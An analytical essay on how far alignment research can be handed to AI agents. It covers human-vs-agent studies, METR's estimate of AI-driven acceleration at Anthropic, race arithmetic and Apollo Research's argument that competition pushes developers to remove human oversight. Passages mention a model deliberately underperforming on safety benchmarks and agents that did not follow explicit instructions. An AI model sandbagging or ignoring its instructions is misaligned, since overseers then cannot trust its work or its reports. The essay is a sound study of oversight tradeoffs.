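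### Were the contests fair to people?

Both Anthropic studies report that agents outperformed people, but neither compared them on equal terms. For the August study, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They averaged 2.5 years of work in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea as written.

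The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the agents could see their scores and try again, and the winning method was the best of roughly 150, whereas the people got one attempt and never saw a score.

The scoring rule made this handicap severe. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero. If a small adjustment then closes 5% of the gap on the third, the score jumps to about 23%. An agent can see the zero and look for that adjustment, which isn't possible for a person who has already submitted her idea. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, which may reflect the rule as much as the ideas. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems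 and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

In the weak-to-strong study, people had a week to iterate, but they spent it tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to come up with their own.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares people and AI models more fairly. It uses eight AI research tasks and separates designing experiments from running them. A "researcher", either a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, the same one in every run, implements it and reports the results, and the researcher decides what to try next. Everyone gets 40 hours on one chip. The 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, could learn from each result just as the models could. The best human attempt at each task set the standard.

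Jaffe and Sherburn compare the two with a "compute multiplier":

compute the expert needed to reach a given score ÷ compute the model needed to reach it.

If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind Anthropic's August agents, had a multiplier of 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it was about level with the experts when they could iterate too. The tasks differ from those in the August study, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the agents' easy win came from their extra attempts.

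Newer models have since moved ahead. Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3 (1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run, and the best multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores, ignoring compute use, have doubled only about every 15 months. Still, people can no longer claim to be better at choosing the next experiment when the problem is fixed and a reliable score comes back quickly.

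### Do human starting ideas help?

Developers may care more about whether human direction helps agents than about who wins a contest. The August study tested this by comparing 30 new runs that each started from one of the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving each of five parallel agents a different human idea didn't help either. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

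The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the guided agents had to implement the human idea faithfully at first but could then drop it if something else worked better. A bad idea therefore did them little harm, and they might have found a good one on their own. Both groups had also read the same survey of published research, presumably written almost entirely by people. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on a technique from one human paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They call this single run only suggestive, but it fits the view that the agents could do without one researcher's new idea because they already had thousands of older ones.

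In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, nine agents that were each assigned a different direction by the researchers improved faster and achieved better final results than nine that chose their own. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own labels. The researchers contributed little. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, quotes their description of each direction as "very ambiguous and short", for example a suggestion to combine two existing techniques. In preliminary tests, the agents performed worse when people prescribed their workflow in detail.

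The studies may disagree because the later agents ran on a newer model and had a shared literature survey, which could have given them the variety that the earlier agents got from people. Variety also had no visible relation to performance in the August study. Or the earlier result could be luck, because it compares one team of nine with another. The safest reading is that human directions helped by adding variety, and that a developer can now get that variety in other ways.

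If the directions helped, it wasn't because they were right. Wen and colleagues write that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. If experienced researchers can't predict which methods will work on a problem with a clear score, it isn't worth waiting for them to choose one when an agent can try them all.

### When nobody supplies a score

Opus 4.8 did badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on this model the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was how the personas that a language model adopts are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind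 of model have shifted from what it expects. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and extra credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering except for one software bug, which the researchers fixed. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in loops of errors, which did not happen. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

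The agents went wrong in how they pursued their starting ideas, which resembled the human authors' own. They tested the most ambitious ones on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, found nothing, and gave them up within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents then spent days refining the weaker claims that were left, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

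The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found most serious. But the reviews also contained many minor complaints, and the agents gave all the comments similar weight. They responded to basic objections to the research design by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

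The study covered only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. This might have made them harsh, though they said the faults were not subtle. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

No run had a human adviser, so the agents' failure doesn't prove that people would have prevented it. Ten minutes with a supervisor on the first evening might have been enough ("your dataset is too small to rule this out, so get a bigger one"). But the agents might also have followed the advice badly, as they did with the AI reviewers' advice and several of their explicit instructions. A version of the study in which a researcher comments once a day would be inexpensive and would measure the value of human direction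 more directly than anything so far.

*TasteVal* tests how much a score helps in a more controlled way. For four of its tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had seen the score when they set the standard, so they might have done worse without it too. But both multipliers fell by about half, as one would expect if an agreed measure replaces much of the judgement a task would otherwise require.

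The transcripts also show that the best human researchers first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment. Skipping these repeats does little harm when a reliable score soon exposes a false lead, but much more when the result is used to argue that a system is safe.

*TasteVal* doesn't support the common argument that human direction adds originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the AI submissions by how new they were, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. The experts mostly combined known components, and 8% of the time they changed one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

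### How often people step in

People at OpenAI work with agents every day and often help them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own researchers, looks at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, more than half of the tasks of this length that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention.

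OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents' estimated rate of success without help rose between March and October from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, and from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. These figures measure something different from the September one. For example, if agents succeed at 60 of 100 tasks and people step in on 33 of those 60, more than half of the successes needed help, and the unaided success rate is 27%.

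It isn't clear how much of the help was direction, because the count of interventions doesn't distinguish suggesting a new plan from supplying a missing password. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may also come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

Agents' success varies a lot with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that they succeeded at only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and evaluating models. This figure matters for alignment, which depends heavily on good tests. It also suggests that "agents can do the engineering" is too broad a claim, at least inside a company with its own large, complicated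 systems.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

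Researchers may give themselves too much credit when they remember where an idea came from, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. It does show a change over two months, in the part of the work where one might expect good feedback. The staff don't seem to regard their lead as secure. One told OpenAI they had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for long.

They are much readier to do without human engineers. In an internal poll, Infobae reports, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. That is a strong vote on execution and says little about direction, which the September report assigns to people. They set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system, pause it or deploy it. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of the text that agents produced.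 (A plan can be very short, so its share of the text understates its importance.)

### Turning a worry into a measure

In the Anthropic studies, people did their most important work before the agents started. They had noticed that models flatter users, defined sycophancy precisely enough to test for it, and built several tests that don't all measure the same quirk. Chen and colleagues found that when agents optimized against a single benchmark, the resulting method failed to generalize. Methods generalized much better when agents used three to five benchmarks from different sources, which people had chosen and validated.

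David Africa, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, had argued in March that this is where alignment research is stuck. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts the work into four categories:

- **Specified execution**, such as running a known experiment with given settings. He expected AI to take over nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months.
- **Open-ended technical work** within a field, such as adapting a known technique to a new setting.
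- **Formalization**, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question. An example is defining "deceptive alignment" (a model's pretending to share its developers' aims) well enough to write a test and be confident that it tests the right thing.
- **Strategic judgement**, such as deciding which threats the field should worry about.

Africa thinks that formalization and strategic judgement are the bottleneck. AI can suggest 20 ways to make a concern precise, but a person has to recognise the one that captures what mattered about it. He expected AI to make people perhaps twice as productive at formalization, with no larger change in the 18 months to September 2027. He adds that good direction becomes more valuable as execution gets easier, which Amdahl's law also implies.

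He has little direct evidence. According to three of his team's five research agendas, the right precise questions had not yet been found, and he calls the quantitative evidence on formalization "Thin!" He also has a stake in the answer, because he describes strategic judgement as his team's core function.

Later results mostly fit his account. Wen and colleagues, who want to automate as much as they can, also conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed partly at formalization. Their reviewer on the personas project complained that the traits looked hand-picked and that one measure might be circular, but the reviewer was Africa himself, so this isn't independent support. The other paper had a different reviewer, who rejected it more firmly. Even the revision of Anthropic's August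 study is a small concession. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The revised version drops "objective", and its title now limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

Most of this shows only that people do the formalizing at present, not whether they must. The closest thing to a test of that is a by-product of *TasteVal*. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, the models built substitutes for it in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test, which is a more sensible approach. Guessing how somebody else will measure success is much easier than deciding what should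 count as success, but it is a step in that direction, and the newer model was better at it. I would not put much weight on Africa's 18 months.

Benchmarks for AI safety research could help settle the question, but only a few narrow ones exist. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) names AuditBench and SAEScientist-Bench, which each cover one aspect of the field, and calls for a large benchmark that covers all of it. It would show developers which tasks they can safely delegate and to which models. It could also reveal a model that is surprisingly bad at safety research or is deliberately underperforming. Laboratories might compete for the top ranking, and frmsaul would welcome that competition.

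Such a benchmark would probably consist of problems with numerical answers, and frmsaul accepts that people would still decide which numbers are worth raising. It would therefore measure the part of alignment research where agents already do well. To test Africa's claim, someone would have to give agents a vague worry that experts have privately turned into a good test, then have those experts grade the tests the agents design. This would apply the method of Kirgis and colleagues one step earlier in the research.

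### Which human steps a project could drop

A developer who wants to reduce the human share of a project can start by letting agents search for methods. Where people have agreed on a good measure and agents can test ideas easily, these experiments give no reason to make agents wait for a person to propose a method or pick the next trial. Agents can also take over most of the coding, with exceptions for large in-house systems. Detailed instructions about how agents should work seem to make the results worse.

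People should keep choosing the measures, and should check on open-ended projects early, before the agents have discarded the best ideas. The case for people choosing the measures is stronger, because the agents' successes depended on those measures. The case for early checks rests on agents' failures without them and on the interventions at OpenAI, but nobody has yet compared the same project with and without a supervisor.

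None of the studies tests the decisions that make up the overall design. No agent had to choose which alignment failures matter most, explain how fixes for deception and power seeking fit into one argument that a system is safe, or judge when the evidence for that argument is good enough. *TasteVal* leaves out even the choice of research problem. The August study came closest, with agents working on all ten failures at once, but people had chosen those failures.

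This gap in the evidence covers most of the time that agents could save. In the earlier example, a 50-week project includes ten weeks of human work, and agents do the rest ten times as fast as people, so the project takes 14 weeks. If people spend three of their ten weeks thinking up methods, handing that work to agents shortens the project to 11.3 weeks. Handing over the other seven weeks as well shortens it to five. The evidence supports the first saving of 2.7 weeks, but the further 6.3 would come from handing over decisions that researchers have not yet given to an AI in any experiment.

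## The argument that human-led alignment research will fall behind

A developer that leaves the overall design to people gives up those last 6.3 weeks, on a project that already takes less than a quarter of its original time. Six weeks would hardly matter, except that alignment research may have a deadline, and faster capabilities research would bring the deadline forward. The argument for giving people a smaller role goes roughly like this:

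1. Automation will make capabilities research much faster.
2. Making advanced AI safe takes a lot of alignment research, and developers have to finish it before AI reaches some dangerous level of capability.
3. Alignment research can't speed up enough to finish in time while people lead it.
4. So the human role in alignment research has to shrink.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith describes the underlying worry as a difference between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, developers use increasingly capable AI to make AI more capable. In the safety loop, they use AI to get better at handling AI safely, but this requires safe access to the AI they use. The capabilities loop can start first because developers can use an agent they don't trust for capabilities work. If the agent finds a cheaper way to train a model, they can measure the saving, but if it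 writes an argument that its successor is safe, they learn very little.

If it does, and safety work still depends on people, Carlsmith expects that "the slow, scarce humans won't have enough time" unless little safety work is needed or developers hold capabilities back.

### An illustrative race

Suppose that, at the pace of research before AI agents, alignment research needs ten more years and the dangerous level of capability is four years away. Even without automation, alignment research would have to go 2.5 times faster to finish in time. If AI then doubles the speed of capabilities research, only two years are left, and alignment research has to go five times faster. By Amdahl's law, if people still do a fifth of the work at the old pace, alignment research could go five times faster only if agents did the rest instantly. With agents ten times as fast as people, it goes 3.6 times faster,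 takes 2.8 years, and finishes about ten months late.

The general rule, with both durations measured at the old pace, is

alignment speed-up needed = (years of alignment work ÷ years until danger) × capabilities speed-up.

The table shows how large a share of the original work people could keep and still finish on time.

| Capabilities speed-up | Years left | Alignment speed-up needed | Largest human share, infinitely fast agents | Largest human share, agents 10 times as fast |
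|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 40% | 33% |
| 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.25 | 31% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 13% | 4% |

The table assumes a steady pace, so it understates how much alignment research must speed up if the capabilities loop keeps accelerating. If capabilities research goes twice as fast for a year and four times as fast after that, it reaches the dangerous level in 18 months, and alignment research has to go 6.7 times as fast.

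The ten-year and four-year figures are invented. The speed-up of capabilities research is the only quantity in the race that anyone has tried to measure.

### How much faster capabilities research has become

The best evidence for the first premise is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that agents did on their own. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic refused a few requests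 for data.

METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about two years of progress in one.

The estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before. Infobae explains that METR's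 number is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR settled on a speed-up of around 2, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. In the illustrative race, a speed-up of 1.3 would leave three years, and a speed-up of 3 would leave 16 months.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of it, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. A rough cross-check gives a lower number. Kwa (2026) estimated that Anthropic's researchers were about 2.5 times as productive in the second quarter, which by Greenblatt's formula would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. But Kwa's data predate the newest internal models, so the two estimates are compatible.

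The index also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR cautions that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much, according to Scripps News. If the dangerous capabilities depend on messy work, such as running a long operation while people try to stop it, the deadline may be further away than the index suggests.

Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but he defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement, in which he also promises that Anthropic will share its own analysis within weeks and says that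 many of METR's conclusions match his. But outsiders have to take a lot on trust, and even with full access, METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

So a modest version of the first premise looks right. AI has probably made capabilities research a good deal faster at one company, on tasks that are easy to grade.

Capabilities research has doubled its speed with people still in charge, which complicates the rest of the argument. METR understood that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the parts of training that matter most, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. Such an acceleration now seems to have happened. If capabilities research can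 double its speed under human direction, alignment research might too.

### What experts expect next

A doubling would not be enough in the example, and capabilities research may not stop at a doubling. Helen Toner and others at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on this question in July 2025, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. The report describes four such pictures, and each would change the race in its own way:

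- **Explosion.** AI does an ever larger part of the research, and each improvement helps to overcome the next obstacle. The gain in productivity goes from 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond. The deadline keeps moving closer, and no human-led project could keep up for long.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over more and more of the research, but each further advance costs so much that capabilities level off early. Human-led alignment research may then have plenty of time.
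- **Amdahl's law.** Some steps resist automation and set the pace for everything else. Capabilities research speeds up to a manageable degree and then stops accelerating.
- **Expanding pie.** Whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that they need a new kind of contribution that only people can make. Progress may be very fast, but people stay central to it.

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away evidence that seems to contradict it. For example, people who expect fast progress can blame a weakness in today's models on gaps in the models' software tools that somebody will soon fill, while those who expect slow progress can say each newly automated task was one of the easy ones.

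METR's result is evidence against the view that AI would leave the pace of research unchanged, but it fits both the early stages of an explosion and Amdahl's law. If agents are ten times as fast as people and research as a whole goes twice as fast, Amdahl's law implies that about 44% of the original work is in steps that AI has not sped up. A repeat of METR's study in late 2027 could help tell the two explanations apart. If those steps stay as they are, making the agents another ten times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 2 to 2.2. A figure of 4 or 5 would mean that those steps were taking less time too.

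Recent forecasts lean towards faster progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, recalls that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team didn't expect a substantial one. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. Company targets and trends drawn from short runs of data are weak evidence, but forecasters who underestimated the last year's progress have some reason to shorten their timelines. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

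The warning may also come late. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder with four rungs: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They point out that data about the top of the ladder may not appear until shortly before full automation. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the upper two rungs. *TasteVal*, which tests how well models choose the next experiment, has since covered part of the third rung.

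### Capabilities research has human steps too

The third premise compares two kinds of research, so it matters what holds back each of them. By the time AI reaches the dangerous level, the amount of alignment work that people and agents have finished, in years at the old pace, is

years until danger × (alignment speed-up ÷ capabilities speed-up).

In the example, alignment research gets through four of its ten years of work whether both kinds of research stay at their current speed, go twice as fast, or go a hundred times faster. The common reply that AI will accelerate alignment along with capabilities therefore shows that automation need not make the race worse. But if alignment research was going to lose without AI, it has to speed up more than capabilities research does to win.

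Alignment research could gain more from AI than capabilities research, because a shortage of compute should slow capabilities research more than it slows conceptual work on a design. Humans also do only a fifth of the work in the example, whereas AI seems not to have sped up 44% of capabilities research yet. If alignment research had so few slow steps, it would already be going 3.6 times faster, well ahead of capabilities research. Nobody knows whether it is, because METR measured only capabilities research.

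The main reason to expect human-led alignment research to fall behind is that benchmarks eventually expose a bad capabilities idea, while alignment has no equivalent test. A capabilities team can therefore drop a human check with less risk than an alignment team can. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about the part of alignment research he calls normal science, where people check experiments and mathematics by well-established methods. He worries more about conceptual research, where people have to judge ideas mostly by thinking about them.

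Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capabilities research, like most other valuable work, also has parts that are hard to judge. These parts slow its automation, and companies have strong commercial reasons to find better ways of judging them. But the better methods might arrive only after capabilities research has left too little time for alignment research, and mistakes in other fields usually do less harm than mistakes in alignment.

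So the third premise is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. The evidence would be much stronger if somebody measured the pace of alignment research as METR measured the pace of capabilities research. That would be hard, since researchers have no accepted measure of progress in alignment.

### How much alignment work is left

The second premise is the least certain. Carlsmith says only that making superintelligence safe is "plausibly" a huge amount of work, and one of the possible alternatives to automation he lists is that the problem is easy enough to solve with a little human labour. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's agents found ways to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour within about two days each, but its human researchers spent much of 2025 on hard, fuzzy tasks and made little progress.

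The amount matters because it decides whether handing over the design would help. Suppose again that capabilities research goes twice as fast, so that two years are left, and that agents are ten times as fast as people. A team that leaves a fifth of the work to people can finish 7.1 years' worth of alignment research in that time. A fully automated team can finish 20 years' worth, if its work is as good. The outcomes are then as follows:

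- If alignment needs less than about seven years of work, people can keep their role and still finish in time.
- If it needs between seven and 20 years, only a team with a smaller human role finishes in time.
- If it needs more than 20 years, even full automation is too slow, and only a later deadline would help.

Someone who thinks people must hand over the design because the problem is enormous may therefore be arguing for the wrong remedy. Faster agents raise the upper limit, which would be 200 years if they were a hundred times as fast as people. The lower limit cannot exceed ten years while people keep a fifth of the work, so the middle range widens as agents improve. This is probably the best form of the argument, but it holds only if the amount of work falls inside that range.

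The deadline is just as uncertain, because "some dangerous level" depends on the precautions a developer takes. A system may be dangerous in careless hands long before it would be dangerous to a developer that uses the best available precautions. The amount of work may also grow, since each new generation of models can behave in ways the last one didn't. A team that solves every problem on its list may then face new ones.

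### Whether the human role has to shrink

Even if all three premises are true, people could stay in charge and slow the work less. Carlsmith points out that human work can contribute to safety without blocking the research. A fully automated process could keep running while people evaluate its results and step in only when they find a problem.

This could be enough to win the illustrative race. Suppose half of the human fifth consists of reviews that agents don't have to wait for, and a separate group of people does them. The human steps that still hold up the project take 10% of the original time, and the agents' work takes another 8%. Alignment research then goes about 5.6 times faster, so ten years of work takes 1.8 years, within the two-year limit. People do as much work as before and keep the same authority. If a review comes a week late and finds a serious flaw, the agents may have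 to redo work that would once have taken ten weeks, but the project loses only about a week. The arrangement suits work that does no harm before anyone reviews it, which excludes a decision to deploy a model. People also still have to spend time understanding and choosing the design itself.

Removing people can also backfire, because agents that can do alignment research without supervision can usually do capabilities research without it too. Suppose the developer takes people out of both, and each then does ten years' worth of work in one year. The team needs that full year to finish its alignment research, but capabilities reach the dangerous level in less than five months, when only four years' worth of the alignment work is done. With people leading both kinds of research, alignment research would go just over a third as fast, but the team would finish 7.1 years' worth before capabilities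 reached the dangerous level.

Handing over alignment research therefore helps only if the developer keeps capabilities research slower, or gives alignment a larger share of the new labour. If a developer puts 5% of its people on alignment and later 5% of its agents, alignment labour grows by the same factor as capabilities labour, so alignment research will still be too slow if it was too slow before. Developers that have always put most of their researchers on capabilities have given little reason to expect they will use their agents differently.

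### Institutions and the decisive 6 to 12 months

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that useful progress in alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers are the main obstacle. It disputes the assumption that the research is limited mainly by capability, so that its productivity will rise along with the risks from more capable AI. On that assumption, some researchers and forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. Some forecasters hope that alignment research can catch up in such a period, when AI is good enough to do the research and not yet too dangerous to use.

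Arithmetic supports part of this argument. To do ten years of work in 6 to 12 months, alignment research would have to go 10 to 20 times faster. Even with infinitely fast agents, that is possible only if the steps AI can't speed up take at most 5% to 10% of the original time. Institutional work has many such steps, including agreeing on what evidence would justify a deployment, giving reviewers access to a company's models, and deciding who can stop a training run. Agents can draft all the documents, but departments would still need time to build trust in each other.

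Anthropic's efforts to apply its own safety policy in 2026 show how long such steps can take. One threshold in the policy concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of capability improvement. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below that level. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

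On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, and that a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Nearly four months had passed since 15 July, which at twice the old speed is about eight months' worth of progress in capabilities. More capable agents might have done the calculations sooner, but people would still have had to agree on how to read ambiguous evidence and what to tell the public.

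The position paper probably goes too far if it means that intelligence is no obstacle at all. The agents that wrote two rejected conference papers had money and time left over but failed because they judged their own results badly. Better institutions would not have fixed that, but a human supervisor might have.

Slow institutions are another reason to think that alignment research will fall behind, which supports the third premise. But they weaken the conclusion, because a developer that lets AI choose the overall design would still have to wait for the same committees, reviewers and agreements. It could save more time by settling the standards of evidence and its reviewers' powers before the critical months begin.

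## Competitive pressure and the spread of delegation

A developer that settles its standards of evidence early could save time and still leave the overall design to people. But it may hand the design to agents if it expects a rival to do so first. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research predict that developers will hand over one function after another, until no person directs, carries out, reviews or approves any part of building the next model.

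### Apollo Research's argument

The argument starts from Amdahl's law, which implies that the remaining human steps take up a growing share of research time as AI speeds up the rest. Competition makes that delay more damaging. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's expectation that, once frontier models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". A developer that waits for people might then fall permanently behind. So developers delegate execution, then the review of agents' work, and eventually the decisions about what to research and what to release.

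The quotation about a durable lead comes from an Anthropic paper, *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, whose title suggests it is about competition between countries. If it is, the quotation is weaker support for the argument, since one country's industry could stay ahead for years while its companies keep overtaking each other.

The predicted date is also less firm than it looks. Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028, citing an OpenAI report and a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. But The Indian Express describes OpenAI's target as an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. A company could build such a researcher and still have a person approve every large training run and every deployment. Apollo defines handoff as complete only when agents have both the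 ability and the authority to do everything. OpenAI's target concerns ability, so the argument that agents will also get the authority rests mainly on the pressure to go faster.

### Pressure inside one developer

Some of that pressure would exist without any rivals. In the earlier example of a 50-week project, handing the design decisions to agents finishes the work 6.3 weeks sooner. Suppose it also creates a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $150 billion, an expected loss of $15 billion. If each week saved is worth $1 billion, the developer gains $6.3 billion, which is less than the expected loss, so it does better to keep people in charge of the decisions. If each week is worth $3 billion, it gains about $19 billion and does better to hand them over.

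Faster agents hardly change the number of weeks saved, which is 6.3 when agents are ten times as fast as people and 6.9 when they are a hundred times as fast, because delegation can save at most the seven weeks people spend on decisions. But agents a hundred times as fast can do far more research in a week, so each week becomes more valuable. Apollo's claim that the loss from waiting keeps growing is therefore right only if the developer has a use for all that extra research and the computing power to run it.

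A week can be valuable to a lone developer for ordinary commercial reasons, such as chip costs or customers who want the next model. Investors may add to the pressure. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported in November that Anthropic was about to go public, in what could be the biggest share offering ever.

### Two developers who would both rather wait

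Suppose two equal developers, A and B, share profits of $100 billion. To isolate the effect of competition, this example leaves out the value of the saved weeks. If only one developer hands its design to agents, it gets ahead and takes $80 billion, leaving $20 billion for the other. Each developer that delegates creates a 10% chance of an accident, as before, and an accident at either one costs both of them $150 billion, because it frightens customers and brings strict rules for everybody. The table shows each developer's expected profit, in billions of dollars.

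| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | A 50, B 50 | A 5, B 65 |
| A delegates | A 65, B 5 | A 20, B 20 |

A and B would both rather get $50 billion each than $20 billion each. But A is $15 billion better off delegating whatever B does, since it gets $65 billion instead of $50 billion if B keeps people in charge, and $20 billion instead of $5 billion if B delegates. The same is true for B, so both delegate and get $20 billion each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

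The result depends on the numbers. By delegating, A gains $30 billion in profits and loses an expected $15 billion from its own accidents. A would keep people in charge, even as B pulled ahead, if it put the chance of an accident above 20%. Developers accept more risk when a lead lasts. If the leader takes the whole market, A gains $50 billion by delegating and would accept an accident risk of up to 33%.

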